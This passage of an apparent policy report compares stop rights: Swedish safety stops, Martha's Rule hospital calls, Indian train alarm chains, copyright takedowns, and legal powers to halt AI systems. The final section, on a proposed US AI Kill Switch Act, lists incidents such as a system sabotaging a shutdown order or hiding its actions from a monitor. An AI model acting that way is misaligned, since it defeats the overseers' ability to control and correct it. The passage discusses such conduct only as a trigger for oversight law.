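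Australia offers a better opportunity to study the effect of the power to halt work, because representatives there gain it only after training. Researchers could compare workplaces just before and just after the course, using workplaces whose representatives were still on the waiting list as a control group. The course would also teach representatives to spot hazards, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of the knowledge and the power. To separate the two, some representatives would have to receive the training without the power, and it isn't obvious that anyone would agree to that.

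### Whether unions use stops as a weapon

Employers reasonably worry that a union barred from striking while a wage agreement is in force could halt work over safety and get much the same effect.

The most serious official accusation of this kind came from Australia's Cole Royal Commission, a government inquiry into the building industry. It reported in 2003 that unions widely used safety issues as a tool in industrial disputes. Unions rejected the inquiry as politically motivated. The finding also covered walk-offs and disputes in general, so it doesn't show how often elected representatives misused their formal power to halt work.

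In the Stockholm police case, the employer's negotiator said the stop came suddenly, although management had presented an action plan that it expected to work. The representative may have wanted a stronger bargaining position, or may have lost patience with plans. The head of the unit agreed that his people had too much to do.

Swedish safety representatives don't appear to use stops to put pressure on employers. Representatives who wanted to do that would presumably prefer stopping work to requesting a ruling, yet there were about four requests for every disputed stop in 2025. If each of that year's 112 disputed stops had lasted two full days, the national total would have been 224 days of interrupted work, usually on a single task or in a single workplace. Some of the stops that employers accept could still be strategic, but these figures don't include them because an employer who accepts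 a stop doesn't call the Authority.

The Swedish nurses' strike in the summer of 2024 provides a rough check on whether unions use safety stops to back up their demands. If they did, disputed stops in health and social care should have increased that year, but there were 29, the lowest number in the five years on record. However, a union that can strike has less need of safety stops. A better test would look at months when unions were angry but bound by an agreement not to strike, and the Authority's annual totals aren't broken down by month.

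Legal systems discourage misuse of this power in different ways. An Australian court or tribunal can disqualify a representative who uses her powers for an improper purpose, and Ontario's labour board hears complaints about certified members who act recklessly or in bad faith. The American coal contract allows the removal of safety committee members who close part of a mine arbitrarily. These penalties may also deter honest representatives who are unsure. Sweden relies mostly on quick inspections. A stop that an inspector can lift the next day gives little leverage in a wage negotiation, so representatives gain little by inventing a danger and don't need to fear a penalty for being wrong.

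Employers have also tried to change who does the job. Svenskt Näringsliv, the main Swedish employers' confederation, has described a future in which the state money that now supports the unions' regional representatives pays for independent advisers instead. The unions want regional representatives to have access to every workplace with a collective agreement. At present the representatives may visit only workplaces where the union has members and there is no safety committee. Three government inquiries since 2007 have supported the unions' position, Daver reports, but parliament has repeatedly voted the change down. In November 2026 the metalworkers' union IF Metall dropped the demand from its wage negotiations for the time being and began to look at a change in the law instead.

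Requiring consent is another way to keep a representative's own agenda out of somebody else's case. The Swedish Labour Court ruled in October 2026, with three of its seven members dissenting, that safety representatives may not act for individuals who haven't agreed to it (Lund 2026, in *AD*). A similar rule for tenants would prevent an activist from halting a neighbour's case to make a point, but it would also deny help to a tenant who is too afraid of her landlord to sign anything.

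## Hospital data: patients and families who can call for urgent review

Under Martha's Rule, hospital patients in England and their relatives can now call in a separate clinical team if they think the patient is getting worse and the staff in charge aren't responding. Unlike car workers, rig crews and safety representatives, who help to run the systems they can stop, patients and relatives are outsiders. The scheme is the closest measured case of affected outsiders being able to trigger an intervention, because hospitals report each month how many calls they received, who made them and what came of them.

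Martha Mills was 13 when she fell off her bicycle in 2021 and injured her pancreas. She developed sepsis in King's College Hospital, London, and died, although her mother had repeatedly warned that she was deteriorating. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. *Martha's Rule and the perioperative team* (Blackwood, 2026) describes the three parts of the policy that followed. Any member of staff may ask for a review by an independent team, typically the hospital's critical care outreach team. Patients, relatives and carers may trigger the same review at any hour. Staff must also ask every inpatient daily whether they are getting better or worse. English acute hospitals have until 31 March 2027 to implement all three parts.

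A call under Martha's Rule only triggers a review by the outreach team, and the ward continues treatment in the meantime. A stop right would not have helped Martha, because the harm came from something her doctors failed to do. In the case of the tenant with the mistaken notice, the landlord's agent is doing something it shouldn't, so a review would help her only if it finished before the agent filed the case in court. The outreach team is also independent only of the ward, not of the hospital it works for.

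### Who calls, and how often

According to NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), hospitals received 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. Reviewing teams found acute deterioration, a rapid worsening from the patient's usual state, in 32% of these calls.

| Caller | Calls | About acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
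| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that the total has since passed 19,000, with a monthly record of 1,678 calls in July 2026.

These are small numbers for a health service with about 1.5 million admissions a month. The 1,180 calls in March 2026 were one for every 1,270 admissions, or five or six per reporting hospital site. If each admission had produced mistaken calls at the rate assumed for a shift in the packing plant, there would have been 3,000 mistaken calls alone. This comparison understates how readily people would call, because some hospitals still run the scheme only on certain wards, according to NHS England's *Martha's Rule*, and many patients have never heard of it.

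Martha's mother, Merope Mills, recalls in BBC News' *Mother behind Martha's Rule shares scheme's early success* that some people predicted before the launch that patients would call to complain about the food or ask for a cup of tea. Hospitals classed 1,014 calls, or 8%, as non-clinical concerns. These may include some calls of that kind, but there were far fewer than the sceptics expected.

### How many calls are justified

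The answer depends on what a call is supposed to achieve.

| What counts as a justified call | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| The patient was deteriorating and went to intensive care, a specialist or another higher level of care | 574 | 4% |
| The patient was deteriorating and had either a transfer or another change of treatment | 2,504 | 19% |
| The patient was deteriorating | 4,336 | 32% |
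| The patient was deteriorating or had another clinical problem, such as delayed medication | 7,676 | 57% |

For a review trigger, even the strictest of these shares may be high enough. A needless call takes some of an outreach nurse's time, while a patient whose deterioration is missed can die. If anything, the 29% figure for families suggests that many of them wait too long to call. The same share would look much worse for a stop right. If each call had suspended the patient's treatment, about two in three would have done so without a deterioration to justify it.

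Staff who called were right about deterioration twice as often as families, as one would expect of insiders who can read the charts. Staff can also raise most of their worries in other ways, so they probably call the helpline only about serious ones. But families made many more calls, which identified 2,814 cases of deterioration, compared with 1,153 from staff calls. Restricting the helpline to staff would have nearly doubled the share of calls that were justified, but it would have missed almost three-quarters of the cases the helpline found.

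The share of calls that concern deterioration seems to be falling as the scheme grows. NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* put it at 34% up to December 2025. Subtracting those figures from the March totals leaves 3,362 calls in the first three months of 2026, of which 879, or 26%, concerned deterioration. This is a rough estimate, since hospitals revise their data, and NHS England's *Martha’s Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing one release with another. Hospitals that joined late may also classify calls differently.

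However, an outreach nurse's anonymous account in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026) fits the trend. The nurse says that a similar local service received five to ten calls a month for years, mostly from people with a real worry about a patient's condition or care, but that wider publicity has brought more calls about complaints and waiting times. Even so, the number of deterioration cases found rose from about 216 a month before January to about 293 a month after it, partly because more hospitals were taking part. A scheme can therefore find more patients in trouble even as the share of justified calls falls, provided that the responders can keep up.

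A quarter of all calls were about communication, including plans for going home. *Getting rights right*, an ethical critique of the policy, argues that the lack of a right to a second opinion cannot by itself explain Martha's death, which also involved clinicians who were unwilling to listen and reconsider. A helpline gives relatives a way round such clinicians, but the call figures don't show whether it changes how those clinicians behave the next time.

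### Patients whom the standard score misses

Hospital nurses already convert a patient's heart rate, temperature and other vital signs into an early warning score, and a high enough score triggers a review without anyone having to complain. Martha's Rule would add little if it only triggered the same reviews.

From June 2025 to March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. The score was high enough to trigger a review without the call in 439 of these cases, and too low in the other 1,816. Of those 1,816 calls, 254 led to a transfer and 994 to another change of treatment. In total, 1,248 of the 1,816 calls (69%) led to a change in care that the score alone would not have prompted at that time.

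This is probably because relatives use different evidence. NHS England lists not eating and changes in behaviour among the subtler signs of deterioration, and a mother knows how her daughter normally talks and eats. In the theory of stop rights, relatives are the most useful kind of additional holder because their blind spots differ from everyone else's.

In the 439 cases with a high score, someone still called, and 82% of those calls led to a transfer or a change of treatment. The published figures don't show whether the score had only just crossed the threshold or had crossed it hours earlier and nobody had come. In the second case, relatives would have been making up for an alarm that staff had ignored.

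These figures don't show how many lives the calls saved, because there is no control group. A doctor might have noticed the same problem on the next round, or the score might have risen an hour later and triggered the review. The "other changes of treatment" also vary widely in importance. Between June 2025, when hospitals began to record them in more detail, and March 2026, this category included 444 calls that led to scans, blood tests or other investigations, and 57 that led to end-of-life care, which may have been the right decision but was not meant to save the patient's life.

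Without the missing comparison, estimates of how many lives the calls saved can vary widely. For the 254 transfers of patients with a low score, if staff would have noticed 80% of the patients in time without a call, and a late transfer would have killed one in five of the rest, the calls saved about ten lives. If staff would have noticed 95% in time and a late transfer would have killed one in twenty of the rest, the calls probably saved nobody. Both assumptions fit the published figures equally well. NHS England says in its announcements that the scheme is saving lives. It very likely has saved some, but the data can't be used to estimate how many.

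*Patient and relative understanding of Martha's Rule* cites an estimate that failures to manage patients with clear signs of deterioration cause 620 avoidable deaths a month in England. Calls have led to an average of 30 transfers a month. If the estimate is about right, the transfers prevented at most about one in twenty of these deaths, and that assumes every transfer saved a life, which is hardly possible.

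### Who is least able to call

Patients and families can call for a review only if they know they can. In September 2025, researchers evaluating Martha's Rule surveyed 2,047 members of the public and found that 32% had heard of it, most of them through the news. According to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months*, people with higher education were four times as likely to know of it, and awareness was 40% higher in upper income groups.

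The survey was part of an interim evaluation, published in 2026, that also looked closely at three hospital sites. Patients, families and staff there felt that the rule helped them to be heard. But the evaluators found barriers for isolated people, young people without a guardian, older adults, people with disabilities, cognitive impairments or poor literacy, people from poorer backgrounds or ethnic minorities, and those who struggle with the language. Many of these people would also be among the patients who most need someone else to speak up for them.

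In the national data, patients from the poorest areas account for a disproportionate share of deterioration calls, the opposite of what the above would suggest. Patients from the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 25.8% of these calls and 21.3% of hospital care episodes, while those from the least deprived fifth accounted for 14.5% and 18.2%. Relative to the amount of hospital care they received, the poorest group had about one and a half times as many deterioration calls as the richest.

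Posters on the ward may reach people who missed the newspaper articles. Poorer patients may also deteriorate more often, in which case they could be calling more than others but still less than they need to. The hospitals that joined first, where most of the calls were made, may not be typical either. NHS England collects these details only when a call turns out to concern deterioration, so nobody can tell whether poorer families make more or fewer calls about other things.

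Other gaps do match the evaluators' concerns. Children under 16 accounted for 9.2% of care episodes but 6.7% of deterioration calls. Of the 323 such calls about patients aged 18 or younger, none came from the patient, so in practice a teenager without a relative at the bedside had to rely on staff. People in ethnic groups outside the main census categories were also under-represented, accounting for 2.9% of episodes but 2.0% of calls.

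The daily question about feeling better or worse partly solves this problem, since the patient doesn't have to know about a helpline, find the number or risk annoying anyone. It prompted 448 deterioration calls, and 80% of those led to a transfer or a change of treatment. A landlord's software could similarly be required to ask a tenant whether the ledger is right before sending a notice to quit. That would help a tenant who would never dare to object unprompted, but only if somebody read the answer.

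### Why trials and counts disagree

Researchers have run randomised trials of a related idea, emergency teams that hospital staff can call to a deteriorating patient. The MERIT trial randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce such a team or to carry on as before. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes two months of baseline measurement, followed by four months of staff education and six months with the team in operation. The researchers compared the total number of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care per hospital admission, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

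That result doesn't prove the teams were useless. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* points out that MERIT had too few hospitals, given how much they varied. Staff in MERIT also made little use of the new teams, with 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions after four months of preparation. The surgical study, which found lower mortality among patients at a single hospital, had 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients after a year of preparation.

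If MERIT's call rate was too low to show an effect, Martha's Rule has little chance of showing one in overall death rates. Its rate in March 2026 was about 0.8 calls per 1,000 admissions, less than a tenth of MERIT's. At that rate, a hospital with 50,000 admissions and 1,000 deaths a year would receive about 40 calls, and about two of them would lead to a transfer. Even if both patients would otherwise have died, the difference would be too small to detect, because chance alone can move the hospital's yearly deaths by about 60 in either direction.

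NHS England describes a transfer to intensive care after a call as a potentially life-saving intervention, but in the MERIT trial an unplanned admission to intensive care counted as an adverse event. A team that spotted sick patients early and moved them quickly could therefore prevent deaths and cardiac arrests while increasing unplanned admissions, and the combined total of the three might hardly change.

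Other controlled studies are more favourable. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes a randomised trial by Priestley and colleagues in which a nurse-led outreach service reduced deaths in hospital. A Cochrane review screened nearly 5,000 potentially relevant studies, found that only this trial and MERIT met its criteria, and judged the evidence inconclusive.

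Many of the remaining studies compare a hospital before and after it introduced a team. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* cites one in which unexpected deaths fell from 3.77 to 2.05 per 1,000 admissions, though other studies found no improvement. Such a fall may have causes other than the team. A French study in *French Intensive Care Society, International congress (2016)* is stronger because it followed four hospitals, only one of which introduced a team. Unexpected deaths at that hospital fell from 21.9 to 17.4 per 1,000 admissions, with no significant change at the other three. But the hospital wasn't chosen at random, and a single hospital may improve for reasons unrelated to the team.

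All these studies test the effect of introducing an emergency team that staff can call. Martha's Rule mostly gives relatives access to a team that already exists, so its added effect is probably smaller. The same is true of two older schemes, Condition H in US hospitals and Ryan's Rule in Queensland, Australia, which also let patients and families call for urgent help. A count of calls under either scheme would have the same weakness as the English count. To show that letting families call the team prevents deaths, researchers would have to compare hospitals that had the same emergency team but differed in whether families could call it.

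According to NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation*, it is not yet known whether the rule reduces deterioration across all groups of patients. NIHR, England's public funder of health research, is paying for a three-year study that began in July 2026. Comparing the first hospitals with those that joined later would be difficult, because the first ones volunteered and may already have been better at listening to patients and families.

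The expansion to emergency departments offers a cleaner test. A pilot in seven hospital trusts received only 69 calls in about half a year, some of which led to urgent surgery or intensive care. The remaining departments are due to join in phases by March 2028. If the NHS chose the order at random, the departments still waiting would serve as a control group. With so few calls, any effect on deaths would again be too small to detect, but researchers could compare how long deteriorating patients waited for treatment.

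## Public records: train alarms and copyright takedown notices

Kumar's *Alarm Chain Pulled 59 Times in Palakkad Railway Division* (2026), an article in the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi, reports that 20 of the 59 times passengers pulled the alarm chain in that division of Indian Railways in September 2026, they had a genuine reason. The share is similar under Martha's Rule, where about a third of calls concern a patient who is deteriorating. The other calls do little harm because treatment continues during the review, whereas pulling the chain stops the train.

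Almost anyone can pull a train's alarm chain or send a copyright takedown notice, and both usually take effect before anybody checks the reason. These two stop rights are the strongest evidence that such rights can make a system brittle.

### The alarm chain

In 1864 a robber murdered a banker, Thomas Briggs, in a London train compartment where passengers had no way to alert the crew. Four years later, Parliament required railways to give passengers a way to call the crew on trains that ran more than twenty miles without stopping. It also set a fine of up to £5 for using the alarm without good cause.

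On a traditional train, compressed air in a pipe along the carriages holds the brakes off. Pulling the alarm chain opens a valve that lets air out, so the brakes come on even if the driver does nothing. A crew member then has to find the open valve and reset it before the train can move again.

India has published figures on misuse of the alarm chain for at least seventy years. The government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that passengers pulled the chain 43,295 times in 1955 and that 87% of the pulls were misuse (Lok Sabha 1956). The railways carried roughly 1.3 billion passengers that year, so there was about one false stop for every 34,000 journeys. The packers in the earlier example made false stops about 70 times as often. But a train carrying 1,000 people would still have had a false stop on about 3% of its trips, so a very small share of passengers can make trains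 run late.

Passengers mostly pull the alarm chain for ordinary reasons. Misuse of the chain delayed 86 trains on Eastern Railway in May 2026, according to Prokerala's *Unauthorised alarm chain pulling delays 86 trains on Eastern Railway in May* (2026). Eight passengers wanted to get off near their villages, five had slept past their stations, six had boarded the wrong train and one had dropped a phone out of the window. Ten said they had pulled the chain by accident, and in two other cases people had hung heavy luggage from it. The average halt lasted up to 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the division. If each of the month's 72 recorded cases caused a 14-minute halt, the stopped trains lost about 17 hours in total, not counting delays to the trains behind them.

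The railway decides which reasons are genuine. Ten of the passengers pulled the chain because they or their relatives had failed to get on or off. This reason could cover both a man who was late and a mother whose child was still on the platform.

Some alarm-chain stops are planned. On 1 December 2025, police hid along a stretch of line in Goa where people were pulling the chain to get off between stations. They caught 31 people, including a leader, according to Konkan Railway's *Passengers Apprehended for Unauthorised Alarm Chain Pulling on Train No. 12742*. A court fined the leader 1,100 rupees and the others 600 rupees (about $7) each.

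Other recent counts cover individual railways or divisions. The table's figures for Central Railway come from Free Press Journal's *Central Railway Registers Over 11,000 Cases Of Alarm Chain Misuse*, those for Delhi from The Patriot's *Over 5,100 people held for misuse of alarm chain in Delhi Divison*, those for Konkan Railway from its own *Crime Figures* (2026), and those for the Bhusawal division from Sajgure's *Nashik*.

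| Railway or division | Period | Recorded cases | People arrested or penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Railway | April 2023 to June 2024 | 11,434 | 9,657 |
| Delhi division | 2025 | Not given | 5,180 |
| Konkan Railway | 2025 | Not given | 222 |
| Eastern Railway | May 2026 | 72 | 58 |
| Bhusawal division | April to July 2026 | 722 | 674 |

Arrests are a poor measure of misuse because they also depend on how much effort police put into enforcement. Arrests on Konkan Railway more than doubled from 103 in 2024, while those in Delhi fell from about 430 a month in 2025 to 370 a month in early 2026.

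The railways now catch most people who misuse the alarm chain. In 1955 they prosecuted 600 people, fewer than 2% of offenders, because they could not identify the rest. In Bhusawal they penalised 674 people for 722 pulls, yet passengers there still pulled the chain about six times a day. The average fine was about 350 rupees ($4), which may be less than the cost of missing a train. The law allows up to a year in prison, but the maximum fine of 1,000 rupees was set in 1989, and prices have risen roughly tenfold since then.

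### The deaths near Jalgaon

On 22 January 2025, passengers on the Pushpak Express from Lucknow to Mumbai thought their train was on fire. Some jumped off while it was moving, and somebody pulled the alarm chain. The train stopped on open track near Jalgaon, in the Bhusawal division, and many more people climbed down. The Karnataka Express, coming the other way, hit them and killed thirteen.

ANI's *Misuse of emergency chain led to Jalgaon train accident* (2025) reports that the state's deputy chief minister traced the rumour to a tea seller who had shouted about a fire, while the junior railway minister blamed seven people for misusing the chain. Early reports in the Lokmat Times mentioned sparks, possibly from a hot axle or binding brakes, but a Railway Board official quoted by India Weekly (2025) denied that any spark or fire in the coach had caused the alarm.

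No independent inquiry seems to have settled the matter. The Commission of Railway Safety at first planned to investigate, according to Telangana Today's *Commissioner of Railway Safety to probe Jalgaon train accident* (2025). The Commission answers to the aviation ministry to keep it separate from the railways. The railways then appointed a committee of five senior railway officers, whose findings don't appear to be public. The Commission's *Annual Report for 2024-2025* (2026) lists eight serious accidents it investigated that year. Jalgaon is not among them, although it killed more people than any of the eight. The rules usually exclude cases of people run over on the track, unless a commissioner decides the case needs an inquiry.

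The passengers probably didn't misuse the chain. Someone who sees others jumping from a moving train has a good reason to stop it, whatever started the panic. If seven people did pull the chain, a rule requiring two or even five to agree would not have prevented the stop. This is the problem with shared rumours raised in the packing-plant example.

The stop also left the train unsafe. Passengers could climb down beside a track still in use, and a curve limited the other driver's view, according to Free Press Journal's *Avoidable Deaths On Rails*. A crew member who could speak to the whole train might have kept people inside. A passenger activist quoted in Free Press Journal's *Jalgaon train tragedy* called for public address systems and an intercom to the crew. The Commission of Railway Safety notes that India's newer Vande Bharat trains have emergency talk-back units. Their doors also stay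 closed while the train is running.

### Delaying the stop

A tunnel can be an even worse place to stop. In November 1972, fire broke out in the dining car of a Japanese night express inside the Hokuriku Tunnel. The crew stopped the train at once, as the rules then required, and 30 people died. Japan's railways later changed the rule so that a burning train keeps going until it leaves the tunnel.

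Many railways now treat passenger alarms in a similar way. Under the EU's technical rules for new trains, an alarm activated while the train is at a platform or leaving it applies the brakes directly, because somebody may be caught in a door. Anywhere else, the alarm sounds in the cab, and the brakes come on automatically unless the driver acknowledges it within about ten seconds. After acknowledging it, the driver can talk to the passenger and carry on to a station or the far end of a tunnel.

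A driver's failure to respond to the alarm is treated as a sign of danger, as with Toyota's andon cord. But the passenger loses some power, because a driver who misjudges the problem can override the alarm.

The worst known case of staff delaying a stop happened near Eschede, in northern Germany, on 3 June 1998. The steel tyre of a wheel broke on a high-speed train travelling at 200 km/h, and a piece of it came up through the floor beside a passenger's family. The passenger could have pulled the emergency brake, but he moved his family out of the carriage and went to find a conductor, who said he had to see the damage before stopping the train. Before they could stop it, the train derailed and hit a road bridge, which collapsed. The accident killed 101 people.

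The tyre broke about 6 km before the crash site, and the train covered that distance in less than two minutes. Hard braking could have stopped the train in roughly 1.5 km, so the passenger had about 80 seconds to pull the alarm and stop it before the bridge. Braking might have derailed the damaged train anyway, though probably at a lower speed and away from the bridge.

A ten-second delay would have used up about 560 metres of those 6 km, while waiting for the conductor to look used up all of it. A short delay that ends in a stop unless the driver acts is therefore much safer than requiring staff to confirm the danger first.

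### How a takedown notice works

A takedown notice lets a copyright owner have material removed from somebody else's website. Its legal basis is section 512, which Congress added to the US copyright statute in 1998. Project DisCo's *DMCA Safe Harbors Again in the Spotlight* explains that an internet service is not liable for its users' infringement if it quickly removes material that a copyright owner complains about. A service may refuse, but it then risks being sued, so it has a strong reason to comply.

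For a video or a page on a hosting service, the procedure has five steps:

1. The copyright owner or an agent sends a notice that identifies the work and the copy, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
2. The service promptly removes the material and tells the person who posted it.
3. That person may send a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. It must include a name, an address and consent to be sued in a federal court.
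4. The service puts the material back between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant has gone to court by then.
5. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the damage it causes, including legal fees.

The law doesn't require anyone to check the claim between the first two steps. If a small shop's product page disappeared on Monday, 30 November 2026, because of a false notice, and the owner replied the same day, the page would come back between 14 and 18 December, after much of the Christmas trade. The law also doesn't require a search engine to tell a website's owner when it removes a link to the site.

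The poster must swear that the removal was a mistake, while the complainant swears only to being authorised to act for the copyright owner. In 2015, in a case about a home video of a dancing toddler, a federal appeals court held that complainants must consider whether a use is lawful before sending a notice. But an honest belief is enough, even if it is unreasonable, so a careless complainant seldom has to pay the penalty for misrepresentation.

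### Notices sent by software

Google received 734 copyright takedown notices over several years from March 2002, according to an early study cited by CREATe, a copyright research centre. Copyright owners then began using software that searches for titles and sends notices automatically. Over six months of 2013, Google received nearly all of the 108 million takedown requests in a public archive. One notice can contain many requests, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference in counting can't explain such a large gap.

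*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample of 1,826 of those requests. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reported that more than 28% were questionable, including 4.2% that targeted material that plainly wasn't the work in question. At those rates, all 108 million requests would include about 4.5 million clear errors and some 26 million other doubtful requests in half a year.

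A questionable request may describe the work badly but still point to a pirated copy, in which case it is not a false stop. The true share of false stops is therefore probably between 4% and 28%, far below the 87% for India's alarm chains.

A critic on a University of Akron blog objects that the study's sample of 1,826 requests is small compared with the total of 108 million, and that the researchers did not explain how they divided the requests into groups. The sample size isn't a serious problem, because a random sample of 1,826 gives a margin of error of about two percentage points, however many requests there are. A flaw in how the researchers selected the requests would matter more. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* points out that Google funded the research and received most of the notices, so the result may not hold for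 other services. The requests are also thirteen years old.

In the 2017 version of the study, Urban and colleagues stress that humans as well as "bots" made mistakes. They also examined notices about Google's image search, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses, and found about 70% of the requests questionable. One person had sent more than half of the requests, but the share was still over a third without them. People without legal training often used the procedure for complaints that had nothing to do with copyright.

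### Competitors and extortion

Newer figures from YouTube separate abuse from honest mistakes. In the first half of 2021, YouTube judged that more than 8% of the videos people asked it to remove through its public web form were targets of abusive requests, compared with about 0.2% for tools open only to approved copyright owners. YouTube did its own counting, and owners with a large catalogue have more reason to keep their access. Even so, the fortyfold difference suggests that abuse depends heavily on who holds a stop right and what they could lose by misusing it.

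Some people send false takedown notices to get rid of a rival. In November 2023, Google sued two men, alleging that they had used at least 65 accounts to send false notices against more than 117,000 web pages, many of them belonging to competitors. It would be very hard for a shopkeeper to write that many complaints by hand.

Some people send takedown notices to demand payment for withdrawing them. In 2019, YouTube sued a man in Omaha for sending false notices against people who made Minecraft videos. YouTube said he demanded $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin to withdraw them. The notices threatened the video makers' accounts because YouTube closes accounts that receive three copyright strikes. He settled for $25,000 and apologised. Anticommons theory predicts this danger when a stop lasts until the person who made it relents.

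Large errors can also happen without malice. In 2018 a music company's automated service, Topple Track, sent Google takedown notices against pages unrelated to its clients' songs, including one belonging to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The company blamed software faults, and Google withdrew the service's privileged access.

### Why people misuse these two rights

Few Swedish safety representatives or Toyota workers seem to misuse their power to stop work. The table compares their position with that of train passengers and copyright complainants.

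| Stop right | Cost of a false stop to the holder | Others know who stopped it | Software can make the stop | First check | State while stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian alarm chain | A small fine, if caught | Not always | No | Crew, within minutes | Train may be on open track |
| Takedown notice | Rarely anything | The sender may use a false name | Yes, by the million | None required unless the poster objects | One page or video is missing |
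| Toyota's andon cord | A visit from the team leader | Yes | No | Team leader, within a minute | Cars wait at a fixed position |
| Swedish safety stop | Having to justify it to an inspector | Yes | No | Inspector, the same or next day | One task waits, which may be hard on patients |

Two of these differences probably explain most of the false stops. A false stop has few consequences for the passenger or complainant who makes it, and it can benefit them personally, for example by letting a passenger get off near home or a complainant remove a rival's page.

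Identifying people who misuse an alarm seems to help mainly when it leads to a consequence they care about. Nearly everyone who misused the chain in 1955 went unidentified, but being identified has not stopped passengers in Bhusawal. A colleague's annoyance may deter people more than a $4 fine. The comparison between 1955 and Bhusawal is rough because it involves different decades and parts of the country, and nobody knows how often passengers would pull the chain today if the police did not look for them.

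Automation removes the practical limit on how many requests one person can make, which the other three rights rely on. A passenger can stop only the train she is on, but one person with software can send as many takedown notices as a whole industry. It is therefore important to limit each person's requests under any stop right exercised online, including one over AI agents.

The harm from each false stop depends more on how quickly the stop is checked and on what happens while things are stopped. A pull on the cord in Toyota's Kentucky plant delayed the line by a fraction of a second on average, while a false alarm delays an Indian train by about a quarter of an hour and a false notice can hide a page for more than two weeks. The page comes back undamaged, but a train halted on open track puts lives at risk from the first minute.

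These are only four rights, and the differences between them tend to go together, so the comparison can't prove which one matters most.

### What the stops prevent

The figures for misuse don't measure what the genuine stops achieved. The railways' list of valid reasons for stopping a train includes fires, crimes, medical emergencies and accidents while boarding. Nobody seems to publish how many people in such cases would have died if the train had not stopped.

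But the alarm doesn't have to save many lives to be worth the delays. If each of the 39 unjustified pulls in Palakkad held up 1,000 passengers for 15 minutes, the passengers lost 9,750 hours in total, or about 490 for each of the 20 genuine pulls. A person with 40 years left has about 350,000 hours. Even if an hour's delay were as bad as losing an hour of life, the chain would be worth keeping if one genuine pull in 700 saved such a person. Counting delays to other trains and deaths like those at Jalgaon would raise the required share.

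Takedown notices have a different defence. Without them, a photographer who finds her picture on a stranger's website would often have to choose between an expensive lawsuit and doing nothing. Services also benefit, because they can host millions of uploads without checking each one for infringement. Urban and colleagues call the system important but strained, and propose reforms.

Most automated notices also target large-scale, obvious infringement, according to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*. If a site offers little except pirated films, even a sloppy notice is unlikely to remove anything lawful. Karaganis and Urban see a higher risk when the same software is used against sites with mostly lawful content. A service could therefore act immediately on notices against pirate sites and have a person check notices against mostly lawful sites before acting on them.

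The benefit of takedowns to copyright owners is as hard to measure as the number of lives saved by train alarms. Removing a link may save a sale, or the would-be buyer may click on the next link. Platforms publish the number of requests they receive, but nobody can tell from that number how many sales the removals saved. Railways could collect better evidence with little extra work, because the crew already has to find out why somebody pulled the chain. They could also record whether anyone was in danger and whether stopping the train helped.

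## Legal cases: where affected people have halted software or AI

The law mostly leaves the decision to halt an AI system to the company that runs it or to the government. It gives people affected by AI few powers that work as fast as a copyright takedown, in which a copyright owner can have a stranger's web page removed with one email, usually before anyone checks the claim. In France and Germany, works councils, which employees elect to represent them, can sometimes have an AI tool suspended. In a few other cases, people harmed by an algorithm persuaded a court to stop it. Judges in these cases mostly objected to how an employer or agency had introduced the software, and didn't have to decide whether it was dangerous.

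### A stop button for the operator

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to include a stop button, or something similar, that lets the people overseeing a system halt it in a safe state. The Act defines high-risk systems largely by a list of uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The people overseeing a system answer to its operator, which the Act calls the deployer. Under Article 26, the deployer must suspend the system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

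An affected person can try to supply that reason. If a rejected job applicant shows an employer that its recruitment tool discards every CV with a career break, the employer will find it hard to claim ignorance later. But the employer still decides whether the evidence is good enough, and it can no longer use the tool if it accepts that evidence.

Neither duty applies yet. An amendment to the Act, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The list doesn't mention rent collection or eviction notices, so even after those dates, neither article would probably help the tenant with the mistaken notice.

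### Bills that give the button to the government

Many agents run on large general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request that a company restrict such a model or withdraw it from the EU market, according to Goryachev (2026) in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*.

The United States has several bills on the subject but no statute. The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut the system down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a "covered incident".

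An event would count as a covered incident if the system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from a monitor, or pursued a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. It would also count if the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. If a wrongful eviction does $10,000 of damage, as in the earlier example, a rent agent would have to cause 10,000 wrongful evictions to qualify on damage alone. The clause on unintended goals has no minimum, so it could cover a much smaller failure, but only the Secretary can decide that it does.

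The Secretary could order the company to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use rather than shut down the whole model. In the tenant's case, that might mean suspending the landlord's account. This narrower scope is sensible because shutting down a popular model would also halt the work of thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong.

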